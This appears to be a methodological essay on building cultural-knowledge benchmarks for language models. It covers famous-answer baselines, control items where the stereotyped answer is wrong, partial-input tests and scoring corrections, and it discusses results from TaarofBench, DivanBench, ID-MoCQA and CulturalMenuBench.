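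Scoring rules can also penalise sensible responses. Branco and colleagues limited responses to 64 tokens (word fragments) and counted one as correct if it contained the expected text, so a model that asked which country the user meant would get no credit. Such replies may be rare, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can recognise an ambiguous question but seldom ask for clarification. Still, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of Veselovsky and colleagues' city questions when the questions gave no cultural context. Declining is reasonable when a user asks where they probably live.

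On the BLEnD-style questions, which name the country, only Sabiá gains much from the instruction (11 points), possibly because the instruction also specifies the vocabulary of Portugal, which would help a Brazilian model match the expected text. The two sets also cover different subjects, so the country name can't explain every difference between them. A cleaner experiment would rerun the BLEnD-style questions without the word "Portugal".

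### Choosing whether to name the country

A designer who wants to measure knowledge should name the country and make the question hard in some other way. For that purpose, "Who was the first king of Portugal?" is easy but still better than "Who was the first king?" If the question leaves out the country, the score combines knowledge with the ability to infer which country the writer meant, and a model could lose points for knowing more about Brazil than the writer expected.

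A designer who wants to know what users get when they don't mention their country should leave the country out of the question. Mor-Lan and colleagues also distinguish between what a model can answer and what it assumes. The designer then has to decide what the model should assume, and the question's language may not be enough to decide this. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) advises against treating a user's language as direct evidence of their country. For questions about topics such as tax or healthcare, it recommends asking for the location or warning that the rules vary. By that standard, a test in Portuguese should also accept a clarifying question or an answer that covers both Portugal and Brazil.

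Another option is to include some evidence of where the user is. Someone who writes in Portuguese and mentions paying in euros is more likely to live in Portugal than in Brazil. An item like this tests whether the model uses the evidence, and marking the Brazilian answer wrong is easier to justify than it would be without that evidence.

Veselovsky and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without naming the country where possible. Dividing the score without the country by the score with it estimates how much of a model's knowledge appears without a reminder. On Tuguesice-PT, this is 46% for Gemini, 41% for Llama 70B and 65% for Gervásio 70B. The estimate is rough because a model may get different questions right in each run.

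Naming the country also has a drawback when the answer is open-ended. Veselovsky and colleagues asked models for short texts, such as a recipe for a local dish, 30 times per prompt. When the prompt included the country, the texts were more alike, and GPT-4o judged them more stereotyped. GPT-4o is a language model, so its judgment needs checking with people from those cultures. But the results suggest that naming a country, besides resolving ambiguity, may make the famous detail more likely to appear.

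### Do proper names make a question easy?

Branco and colleagues make a similar criticism of BertaQA, a set of three-option trivia questions about the Basque Country. They argue that the names of Basque people and places reveal which culture a question is about, and so probably inflate a model's score. They also object that a model can choose from a list instead of producing the answer.

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about where Julian Retegi, a champion of Basque pelota, was born. The options are Areso, Eratsun and Eraso. The name reveals that the question is Basque, but that doesn't help in choosing between three Basque-sounding places. Removing the name wouldn't make the question fairer, because nobody could tell who it was about.

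A name can even suggest the wrong answer. One question asks what the magazine *Karmel* specialises in, and the options include the life of the Carmelites, a religious order. The correct answer is Basque culture past and present. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus both got the question wrong.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 72% on the Basque questions and 92% on questions of wider interest from the same source, so the names didn't make the Basque questions easy for it. They may still have had some effect, and testing for one would require running the same questions without the names where possible.

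BertaQA also distinguishes specialised models from general ones. Etxaniz and colleagues found that further training on Basque text raised Llama 2 70B's score on the Basque questions by 13.5 points, even when they were asked in English. Gervásio 70B's lead on Tuguesice-PT is about the same, though the models and training differed. Because the Basque questions make the intended culture clearer, the gain on BertaQA is better evidence that the model learned something.

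A writer can keep a proper name if the question is about that person or place, and use answer options that fit the same culture. If the name is only decorative, like Min-jun's, the writer should remove it unless the question needs to signal the country.

### Does a concrete question avoid the stereotype?

Common advice for question writers is to replace a broad question with a specific situation. In *CulturalTeaming*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a tool that helps people write cultural questions and revise them until a model fails. One of its suggestions is to change "What food do Japanese people like?" to "What's a common lunch for Japanese high-school students?" Similarly, a question about transport in India becomes one about an office worker's commute, and a question about leisure in Brazil becomes one about a typical family's Sunday afternoon.

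The lunch question is better than the original because it specifies a group and a meal, so someone could survey students to check the answer. Sushi, many foreigners' first association with Japanese food, is also a less obvious choice for a school lunch. But the question still names Japan and asks for a generalisation. A boxed lunch of rice and fish may be as much a stereotype as sushi, only about a smaller group. The Brazilian example may be worse, since "a typical family" encourages a clichéd answer.

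The tool's instructions for generating these suggestions also tell the AI helper to keep the content so that the answer stays similar. If the helper succeeds, a stereotyped answer will survive the rewrite. A writer who wants to remove the stereotype has to let the answer change, and should check with Japanese students whether it did.

Chiu and colleagues found that revision makes questions harder. On questions written without AI-generated hints, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 61% to 50% by the tenth revision. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of making a question concrete, because the writers could also use other techniques, such as adding "not" to the question. Revision can also make a question harder by making it confusing, so a lower score isn't evidence that the stereotype is gone.

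## Including cases where the famous food or custom is the wrong answer

Rewording a question can leave the stereotyped answer correct, so test writers need to know how high a model could score by relying on stereotypes alone. To estimate this, they can answer every item with the option that outsiders most widely associate with the group, ignoring the rest of the question, and score those answers as if a model had given them. This score is the famous-answer baseline. If it is high, the test needs more control items, which keep the same cultural setting but make the famous food or custom the wrong answer.

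### Measuring how famous an option is

The people who write an item are poor judges of which option is famous, because they may have forgotten what outsiders don't know. It is better to run a small survey of people who have never lived in the country. They see the country's name and the options, without the question, and pick the option they connect with the country most. The choice of outsiders matters, because kola nuts, for example, are familiar in much of West Africa but obscure in Finland. Models learn mostly from English text, so English speakers abroad are a reasonable group to start with.

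Counting words on the web is cheaper, but raw counts can mislead. Suppose two million documents mention rice and 40,000 of them mention Korea nearby, while 50,000 mention kimchi and 30,000 of those mention Korea nearby. Rice has the higher count, but only 2% of its documents mention Korea nearby, compared with 60% for kimchi. This percentage is therefore a better measure, and resembles the one Li and colleagues used to find memorised dishes. It also needs a minimum count, because a dish that appears in only five documents, all about Korea, would score 100% without being famous.

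A text-embedding model can replace the counts. The 40.4% that Chiu and colleagues scored on CulturalBench in this way was in effect a famous-answer baseline. A survey may give a different figure, since what people consider famous doesn't always match what is prominent in web documents. Whichever measure the writer uses, it's important to label the famous options before running any models. Otherwise the writer may be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever a model wrongly chose was the stereotype.

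### How many control items a test needs

Suppose a test has 100 items with four options each, and the famous option is the key in 80 of them. Always choosing the famous option scores 80%. Now suppose a model averages 75% over several runs. That looks good next to the 25% expected from random guessing, but it is worse than a rule that ignores the questions. The model may have scored 88% on the 80 items with famous keys and 23% on the 20 control items:

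0.80 × 88% + 0.20 × 23% = 75%

Another model could score 75% on both kinds of item and get the same total, but it would be much more useful to someone whose situation doesn't fit the stereotype.

The score of 23% on the control items suggests that even the first model sometimes takes the situation into account, although it does no better than random guessing. If it chose the famous option 88% of the time regardless of the question, and spread its other choices evenly over the three remaining options, it would get only 4% of these items right. Twenty control items are too few for a precise estimate. Someone guessing at random on 20 four-option items will usually get between two and nine right, or 10% to 45%.

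Always choosing the famous option is no better than chance when that option is correct in 1/*k* of the items, where *k* is the number of options per item, because random guessing also scores 1/*k*. That share is 25% for four options, 33% for three, and 50% for a yes-or-no question.

Going below that share creates a new shortcut, because a test-taker can avoid the famous option and guess among the others. This scores (1 − *f*)/(*k* − 1), which is also 1/*k* when *f* = 1/*k*, but rises as *f* gets smaller. With four options, the two rules score as follows:

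| Share of items with a famous key | Always choose the famous option | Always avoid it and guess |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0% | 0% | 33% |

The calculation assumes that every item has one famous option. If some items have none, both rules amount to guessing on those items, and the 25% applies to the rest.

However, if 75 of a test's 100 items are controls, so that tacos are the wrong answer to three out of four questions about Mexican street food, the test no longer reflects what people in Mexico eat. A writer who wants a natural mix can use one and report the scores for control items and other items separately.

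### Writing a control item

A control item should have the famous option among its distractors, and a person from the culture should be able to explain why it is wrong. Here is one for Min-jun:

> Min-jun's friend has just moved into a new flat in Seoul and is having a housewarming party. What is Min-jun most likely to take? (A) kimchi (B) toilet paper (C) an umbrella (D) a chess set

Guests at South Korean housewarmings often bring toilet paper or detergent. If a question about this custom offers kimchi as a wrong answer, a test-taker who only knows that kimchi is Korean will probably choose it. The question writer should still check how famous the correct answer is, because articles for foreigners often mention this custom.

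An easier way to make kimchi the wrong answer is to say that the friend hates it. That item would catch a model that ignores the question, but answering it requires reading comprehension and no knowledge of Korea. Both kinds of item can be useful, as long as the writer doesn't count correct answers to this kind as evidence of cultural knowledge.

Customs that apply only under certain conditions are a good source of control items. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes an Iranian superstition that forbids sweeping at night but not during the day. Paying for a meal is polite among Iranian friends after some negotiation, but doing it secretly can offend an older companion. A model that has only memorised the custom will get one case right and the other wrong.

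### Hiding an Indonesian province

Permadi and colleagues tried to block shortcuts by adding a reasoning step. Their benchmark, ID-MoCQA, is based on IndoCulture, an earlier set of questions developed with people from 11 Indonesian provinces. Permadi and colleagues kept the 1,847 questions about practices that IndoCulture labels as specific to one province, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet replace each province's name with a clue. The question about Mrs Gabe's cloth now refers to the region where people perform the Tor-tor dance at important ceremonies instead of naming North Sumatra, so a test-taker has to identify the province and then choose the cloth.

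Claude wrote six types of clue, including geographical features, historical events and comparisons between provinces, in English and Indonesian. This produced 22,164 questions. In a manual check of 3,000, 57% were acceptable as they stood and 26% had serious faults, such as false statements or a leaked answer. Questions that relied on a comparison were the worst, and 68% of them had serious faults.

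Three language models then screened the full set. A comparison with human decisions on the checked sample suggests that about 22% of the questions the models accepted were unacceptable. Claude made further checks and repairs, and translated questions that remained in only one language. Finally, native speakers rated how natural the questions sounded, and the team rewrote the unnatural ones. This left 7,795 questions in each language.

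Some of the remaining cues have nothing to do with the province. In one question that human reviewers considered only slightly flawed, Budi lives in a region with Islamic law and is buying a traditional beverage for his father. The options are crackers, Gayo coffee and a cake, so anyone who knows that coffee is a drink can answer without working out that the region is Aceh.

Three Indonesian graduates who answered the whole set identified the province 95.1% of the time but chose the right answer only 70.0% of the time. GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 all identified the province in over 96% of cases. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right answer about 81% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 about 76%. Random guessing would score 33%.

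The extra step therefore did little to stop strong models from identifying the culture. A model can answer the new question about Mrs Gabe with two associations instead of one, matching a dance to North Sumatra and then North Sumatra to a cloth. Most of the errors come from the second step, which was already in the original question. Two small models with extra Indonesian training scored about 53% on IndoCulture and 51% on ID-MoCQA, so the added reasoning can't have made the questions much harder even for them.

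The human score is also an imperfect measure of local knowledge. On questions about Bali, West Java and Central Java, the graduates averaged 84% and the strongest models 86%. For provinces further from the country's centre, such as Papua and Aceh, the graduates averaged 65% and the models 77%. An Indonesian who has never lived in Papua is partly an outsider there, so the models' lead doesn't mean that they would outscore a province's residents on questions about it.

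### When the well-known dish doesn't fit the occasion

Permadi and colleagues conclude that models tend to choose the best-known cultural information even when it doesn't suit the situation. In their clearest example, about a casual meal out in Aceh, GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 all chose *kuah beulangong*, an elaborate ceremonial curry, over *sate matang*, an everyday dish of grilled meat. A control item should catch this kind of mistake, since the curry is a real and well-known part of Acehnese culture but wrong for the occasion.

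A question about Koto Gadang-style weddings in West Sumatra produced a similar error. All three models gave the bride a *suntiang*, the widely documented headdress of the Minangkabau people, but brides in that style wear a cloth head covering. Another question describes pig slaughter in Papua and a traditional way of cooking on hot stones. The models recognised Papua and said that people would share the meat with relatives and neighbours, but people sell it by the kilogram at the market. Permadi and colleagues attribute this error to a stereotype that traditional communities share everything.

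Other errors seem to come from applying a practice that is common elsewhere. For a death in a Christian Batak family in North Sumatra, the models chose seven nights of prayer, a Muslim custom, over visiting the grave with flowers. They also had the groom's family pay the bride's in West Sumatra, where the bride's family pays the groom's. Choosing the practice most distinctive of the province would have served the models better. A famous-answer baseline wouldn't detect these errors, because the models treated the group as typical of a larger population.

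Permadi and colleagues selected these eight published examples to illustrate the problem, and they don't count how often the wrong answer was the more famous one. They do report that all three models made the same mistake in most of the failures they examined. Three models choosing at random between two wrong options would all agree only a quarter of the time, so something probably drew them to the same answer. It may have been the answer's fame, or the answer key may have been wrong and the models right. To tell these apart, someone would have to label the famous option in each item and have local people recheck the keys. Labelling distractors by type of error, as the Igbo benchmark does, would also help.

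ID-MoCQA leaves out practices that are common across Indonesia, because knowing the province wouldn't help to answer questions about them. This makes sense for a two-step test, but it skews the answer key towards whatever sets a province apart. Even *sate matang*, the everyday answer, is an Acehnese speciality. The test excludes ordinary meals such as fried rice, so a model could score well without knowing what people in Aceh eat most of the time.

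### Taarof, and when to leave it out

The best-studied case involving a custom is Persian *taarof*, a form of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver in Iran may tell a passenger to be his guest, but the passenger should insist on paying. People also decline an offer of tea before accepting it, play down compliments, and let an older person go through the door first.

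Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether models do this when it is appropriate. They wrote 150 scenarios based on academic and cultural sources and had GPT-4 write two variations of each. Native speakers reviewed all 450, which make up TaarofBench. Each scenario describes a place, two roles and a situation, and ends with something the other person says. The model replies in its role. GPT-4 judges whether the reply meets a written expectation, and its judgements matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

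In about 70% of the scenarios, taarof is the right response. The other 30% are control items. In one, an employee brings a traditional drink from their own culture to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive. Declining might seem disrespectful, so the executive should accept. In another, the instructor of a cooking class is unsure about a new recipe and asks a student to taste the cake and give feedback, so a polite refusal would not help.

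Eleven native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn the language from family while growing up abroad) and 11 non-Iranians each answered 30 of the scenarios. This table shows their scores and those of five models, all now old: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra Persian training. The last two columns combine the scores on the two parts, weighted first by their share of the benchmark and then equally. The last two rows give the highest scores a model could get by always performing taarof and by never performing it.

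| | Taarof fits | Taarof doesn't fit | Combined 70/30 | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% | 85% | 86% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% | 68% | 74% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% | 54% | 62% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% | 52–56% | between 55% and 68% |
| Always taarof | 100% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Never taarof | 0% | 100% | 30% | 50% |

A model that performed taarof on every occasion could therefore score up to 70%, slightly higher than the heritage speakers and far above DeepSeek V3's 56.2%, the best overall score of the five models. It would still have to choose the right form each time, such as insisting on paying or declining a gift, but it would not have to recognize when taarof is out of place. If the two parts counted equally, it would score at most 50%, lower than every model and every group of people in the study.

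The published figures are slightly inconsistent. DeepSeek V3 scored 36.6% on the scenarios where taarof fits, so even 93% on the others would give it only about 54% overall. The discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with 70%.

None of these models overused taarof. Much like the non-Iranians, they did badly when it was appropriate and did well only when it wasn't. Removing the words "in Iran" made little difference to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or DeepSeek V3, which suggests that naming the country hadn't prompted them to use its best-known form of politeness. Llama 3's replies were polite by ordinary standards, with an automatic classifier rating 84.5% of them polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met the expectation where taarof was appropriate.

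TaarofBench is therefore evidence that a test can reward overuse of a custom, but not that the tested models overuse it. The models scored 76–93% on the control items, but a model that always accepts offers and speaks directly will do well on those items without any information about taarof. The high scores may reflect a general tendency to respond this way more than an ability to judge Iranian manners.

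### Why an improvement needs checking on both parts

Asking in Persian instead of English raised every model's score on the scenarios where taarof fits, by between 11 and 33 points. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6%. The language may have helped the models recognise when to perform taarof, or it may just have made them perform it more often. Only the control scenarios, where taarof doesn't fit, can separate these explanations, because a model that performs taarof indiscriminately would lose points there. Sadr and colleagues discuss the gain only where taarof fits and leave the control results to a chart in the appendix, so DeepSeek's 32-point improvement is best read alongside that chart. Similarly, when they gave Llama 3 twelve worked examples in the prompt, its score rose from 37.2% to 57.6% where taarof fits, but they report no figure for the controls.

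Their further-training experiments do cover both parts. They trained Llama 3 on some of the scenarios and tested it on 105 others, 78 where taarof fits and 27 where it doesn't. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained the model on good replies. The other, Direct Preference Optimization, used pairs of good and bad replies to teach it to prefer the good ones.

| | Taarof fits | Taarof doesn't fit | Overall |
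|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Both methods raised both scores, so the training didn't simply teach the model to perform taarof everywhere. That is an achievement, and nobody could have known it without the control items. But there are only 27 scenarios, so the rise from 63.0% to 70.4% amounts to two more correct replies.

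Sadr and colleagues describe the better model as approaching native speakers. It comes close in scenarios where taarof is appropriate (79.5% against 81.8%), but trails by about 20 points where it isn't. The native speakers answered a different selection of scenarios, so both comparisons are approximate.

### Accepting a custom but not rejecting its violation

DivanBench, a yes-or-no test of Iranian customs, showed the opposite tendency. Sakhaeirad and colleagues described each of 81 customs and superstitions twice, once with people following it and once with people breaking it. In one pair, an elderly aunt walks into a family gathering, and the younger people either stand up or greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to say whether they acted according to Persian tradition.

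Always answering yes scores 50%, because half the scenarios are violations. These are the results for seven small models:

| Model | Accepts the custom | Rejects the violation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 43% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 31% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 48% | 61% |
| Dorna 2 8B | 91% | 30% | 61% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 84% | 19% | 52% |
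| Aya 8B | 57% | 38% | 48% |

Llama 3.1 has the best average when the violations are included, but without them it would have come second to last and Gemma 3 would have come first. Control items like these can therefore change which model someone chooses based on a benchmark.

Dorna 2 is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra Persian training. That training raised acceptance of customs from 63% to 91% but cut rejection of violations from 73% to 30%. A test that only described people following customs would have shown just the 28-point improvement. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that the model learned to approve of anything that sounds traditional because Persian text mostly mentions traditions approvingly.

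Another explanation is that some models tend to say yes. The right answer was yes whenever people followed the custom, so the design can't separate a bias toward Persian traditions from a general tendency to agree. Reversing half the questions ("Did they break with tradition?") and adding yes-or-no questions unrelated to culture would help. The prompts also cast the model as an expert on Iranian traditions, which may encourage it to assume that people are following them. Some of the violations are also debatable. For example, some Iranian families might not think relatives break a rule by greeting an aunt warmly without getting up. Sakhaeirad and colleagues wrote the items from their own experience and didn't measure whether other Iranians agreed with them.

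These results are consistent with TaarofBench, because a model may approve of a custom when someone describes it and still fail to follow it in its own replies. A benchmark writer interested in both has to test both.

### Right answers for stereotyped reasons

Even on a control item, a model can get credit for a stereotype if the scoring ignores its reasons. Sadr and colleagues tested the effect of gender with 110 pairs of scenarios that all called for taarof. The scenarios in each pair differed only in whether a person was a man or a woman. All five models did better when the user was a woman. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o (43.6% against 30.9%, or 14 more correct replies) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (46.4% against 32.7%, or 15 more).

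Some replies suggest why. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner because her friend paid last time. GPT-4o, playing the friend, insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that in "our culture" the man covers the meal. In another, a woman offers a friend the last seat on a crowded bus. Claude refused it, as taarof requires, but on the grounds that ladies should have the seat. Neither scenario specified that the model was playing a man. Both replies met the taarof expectation, which was all the judge checked.

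A rule such as "men should look after women" happens to produce the right behaviour only when the other person is a woman, which could account for much of the gap. However, Sadr and colleagues cite research suggesting that Iranians may use more taarof with women, so the models could be reflecting a real difference in behaviour. The replies are selected examples, with no count of how many correct answers relied on such reasons. Some non-Iranians in the study reasoned the same way, including one who wouldn't let a woman pay because he was a gentleman.

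Matched pairs expose the problem, because a model with the right rule should do about equally well on both versions when the expected behaviour is the same. A writer can also have the judge answer a second question about each reply, such as whether it gives a generalisation about men, women or the national group as a reason. This should be marked separately, because a reply that insists on paying is still correct even if its reason is a stereotype, and the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. The second mark can't replace the pairs, since it would miss a model that gives no reason.

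### Asking the model to identify the stereotype

Some tests ask about stereotypes directly. For *CultureScope*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) generated questions about Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures in two languages, with about 11,000 for each culture in each language. A quarter are "misleading" questions, meant to test whether a model can identify a cultural bias. The others cover facts, the meaning behind customs, and questions that combine several pieces of knowledge.

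A control item measures whether a model recognises a stereotype, which is a different skill from avoiding one. A model might correctly reject the statement that all Spaniards take a siesta, perhaps only because the word "all" makes it sound false, and still plan a siesta into a Madrid office worker's day. Recognising a stereotype is useful when a user asks about one, but it is weak evidence that the model will avoid the stereotype in other tasks.

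*CultureScope* takes its material from cultural websites and Google results, including tourism portals, and uses a language model to extract the facts and write the questions. Two people checked samples and approved over 99% of the questions. But they were checking whether the question, answer and source material were consistent, and a cliché from a tourism site can pass that check. Before using such an item, a writer should ask local people whether the supposed correction is true, then pair the item with a control in which a model has to act on that correction.

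## Testing for cues by removing information or changing the answer format

Control items take time to write, and the writer needs to know the culture well. A partial-input test is quicker because it uses existing items. The researcher removes part of each item and checks whether a model can still find the key. If it can, the remaining text either contains a cue or makes the missing part unnecessary.

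For the first Min-jun item, three reduced versions are useful. All of them keep the options kimchi, hummus, guacamole and borscht.

| Version | What the model sees above the options |
|---|---|
| Full item | Min-jun lives in Seoul and is taking a dish to a friend's dinner. Which is he most likely to take? |
| Options only | Nothing |
| Without the cultural detail | A man is taking a dish to a friend's dinner. Which is he most likely to take? |
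| Cultural detail alone | Seoul |

To test a whole set of items:

1. Run the model on the full items several times, shuffling the options each time.
2. Run it on the options alone, and tell it to use any strategy it likes. Otherwise it may refuse to choose.
3. Put the question back, but take out everything that identifies the culture, including personal names and currencies.
4. Run the model on the cultural detail and the options, without the rest of the question.
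5. Compare each partial score with chance and with the full score. On 200 four-option items, random guessing usually scores between 19% and 31%, so a score of 30% is no evidence of a cue.

Given only the options, a model should get the Min-jun item right about as often as by chance, so step 2 would not reveal the item's flaw. Step 4 reveals it, because "Seoul" is enough to find the correct answer. In the housewarming item, "Seoul" alone suggests the wrong answer, but without Seoul few people would think of bringing toilet paper to a party. A test that claims to measure more than well-known associations needs items like this, on which models score low at step 4 and high when given the full item.

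Chiu and colleagues' 40.4% on CulturalBench came from a crude version of step 4, and a language model could well score higher.

### From sentence pairs to multiple choice

Partial-input tests became prominent in research on natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on the hypotheses alone, which should have made the task impossible. On six of ten datasets, it still did significantly better than always giving the most common label. On SNLI, a set of about 550,000 sentence pairs, it scored 69%, compared with 34% for the most common label and 89% for the best system that saw both sentences.

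Workers for SNLI read a photo caption and wrote a hypothesis for each of the three labels. Their writing habits made some words appear mostly under one label. If 90 of the 100 hypotheses containing a word are false, a model that has learned this can label most of them correctly without reading the premise. Writers of cultural items can leave similar cues, for example by making the key more detailed than the distractors.

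Poliak and colleagues accept that a model might succeed through background knowledge, which they consider more defensible than exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Famous cultural details are hard to classify this way, because a link such as the one between kimchi and Korea is both real knowledge and a shortcut.

Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the key from the options alone, then tested it on items it hadn't seen. Guessing is easier on some of these tests than on others, so comparing the results requires a correction for chance. Suppose a model knows a proportion *p* of the answers and guesses the rest, with probability *c* of guessing right. Its score is *p* + (1 − *p*)*c*, and solving for *p* gives:

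corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here are the options-only scores on five tests of general knowledge and reasoning, with this correction added:

| Benchmark | Options only | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (picture also removed) | 51% | 10% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% | 66% |

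MMLU and MMLU-Pro have similar raw scores, but the corrected score for MMLU-Pro is almost twice as high. MMLU-Pro has extra wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options make such shortcuts worse. This is also a concern for cultural benchmarks, many of which use a model to write wrong options. The corrected score is best treated as a common scale, not a count of known answers, because models can often use partial knowledge to rule out some options.

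The same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options without training and 41% after training. Prompting finds cues that a model can already use, while training also finds patterns across the whole set of items. A developer who trains on similar items might exploit those patterns, so a large benchmark should have both tests. A benchmark of a few hundred items has too little data for much training, so prompting several different models is more practical.

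### Why a model may not use the cue

A high partial-input score shows that a model could answer without the missing part, but the model may still use that part when it is there. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, using 600 edited examples. They chose examples that a simple model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably thanks to a cue, and rewrote the context so that the right label changed. In one hypothesis, a little girl rides her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, making the hypothesis false, and the new premise puts her in the Sahara, making it true.

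A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep the old label and be wrong. The model Srikanth and Rudinger tested had learned from data full of such cues, yet it gave the new label at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change. When the change made an undecided hypothesis true, it gave the new label only 42% of the time. They conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning but doesn't prove that a model ignores the context. Their model is old and small, but the logic applies to any model. Someone from Seoul could pick kimchi after seeing only the word "Seoul" and still consider the host and the occasion when given the whole question.

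A model can also succeed by reasoning well when part of the input is missing. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on three benchmarks with and without the questions. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test, from the options alone. The study also sorted 180 written explanations from three models by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others involved recalling facts, eliminating false statements or trying to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

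The models may have seen these public questions during training, and a written explanation doesn't always show what produced an answer. Still, this could happen with a cultural test. In the housewarming item, a well-informed model might infer from kimchi and toilet paper that the question is about presents in South Korea, and choose toilet paper. That would take real knowledge of the custom, so a correct answer wouldn't be a good reason to discard the item.

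Reading the explanations can help find faulty items. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the bottle and got the item wrong. An item that lists jollof rice beside pizza, hamburgers and lasagne has the same fault, since one option stands out from the others.

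If adding the question barely raises a model's score, the full score is weak evidence of whatever the question was supposed to test. On SuperGPQA, three of the 12 models scored about as well without the question as with it when they answered immediately. Reasoning before answering widened the gap between the two scores.

### Recognising a dish and knowing where it comes from

Changing what the model sees or how it answers can also show how much a high score depends on the original format. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 587 dishes from a Chinese recipe site, with photos of the finished dish and each cooking step. It has 4,870 yes-or-no questions about the dishes and a separate multiple-choice version with four options. In a typical multiple-choice question, the model has to match a photo to a name, a recipe or a list of ingredients.

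Most leading models scored 94–97% on the multiple-choice version, but all of them did worse on the yes-or-no questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% on multiple choice and 72.5% on yes-or-no. After correcting for chance, these scores become about 95% and 45%, so the gap grows from 24 points to 50. Zeng and colleagues call this a gap between having knowledge and applying it.

Part of the gap between yes-or-no and multiple-choice scores may come from the content of the questions. Four of the ten yes-or-no tasks ask which cuisine a dish belongs to or whether two dishes share a cuisine, and none of the standard multiple-choice tasks do. Scores on the yes-or-no tasks ranged from 93.0% for matching a dish to its recipe to 57.8% for deciding whether two photos show the same cuisine. The models also answered no in 58–65% of cases, although the right answer was no only half the time. Correcting for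 chance doesn't remove the difference in content or the tendency to answer no.

A second experiment kept the four-option format and asked which Chinese regional cuisine a dish belongs to. It used 189 dishes, each shown once as a finished dish and once through its cooking photos. Eight models scored 38–56%. GPT-5.1 fell from 96.6% on the standard items to 48.9%, and the number of options can't explain the drop because it didn't change. The new question is harder, even for people. Five annotators averaged 61.2% on a sample of 100 items. Zeng and colleagues compare the best models' 56.1% with the annotators' majority vote, which scored 69.0%, but the 61.2% average is a fairer comparison because each model answered alone.

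Three models did better when they saw the dish's name instead of its photo:

| Model | Photo of the dish | Name only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% |

Zeng and colleagues had removed words such as "Sichuan" from the 20 dish names that included them, so the names contained no direct hints. GPT-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 67.8% when given both the name and the photo, so the photo added little to the name. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models know where dishes come from but can't use this knowledge when they see a picture. However, the models may connect a dish's name to a region only through a memorised association, so the higher scores are weak evidence that they understand regional cooking.

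Zeng and colleagues also ran a partial-input test, in which they removed all but the first photo from each cooking sequence in a set of 500 items. Three models lost 6 to 12 points on the tasks with cooking photos, while their scores on the other tasks hardly changed. The researchers take this as confirmation that the tasks require reasoning over several steps. But the models still scored 85–92% with a single photo, so most of these items didn't need the rest of the sequence. Removing all the photos would show how many items need a photo at all.

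### Are the wrong answers just guesses?

The 11 model setups averaged 78.4% on Sichuan dishes but 18.8% on dishes from Anhui, an eastern province. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to appearance, because Sichuan food is often bright red with chilli oil, while Anhui's braised ham and bamboo shoots look less distinctive. The Anhui figure comes from only seven dishes, each used twice, so a few unusual photos could change it considerably.

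Fame is another possible explanation. Sichuan cuisine is famous beyond China, and a model that chose it whenever in doubt would do well on Sichuan dishes and badly on Anhui ones. The Anhui score is below the 25% expected from guessing, as would happen if models avoided the obscure option. To separate fame from appearance, someone could count how often the models chose Sichuan when it was wrong, especially for dishes without chilli.

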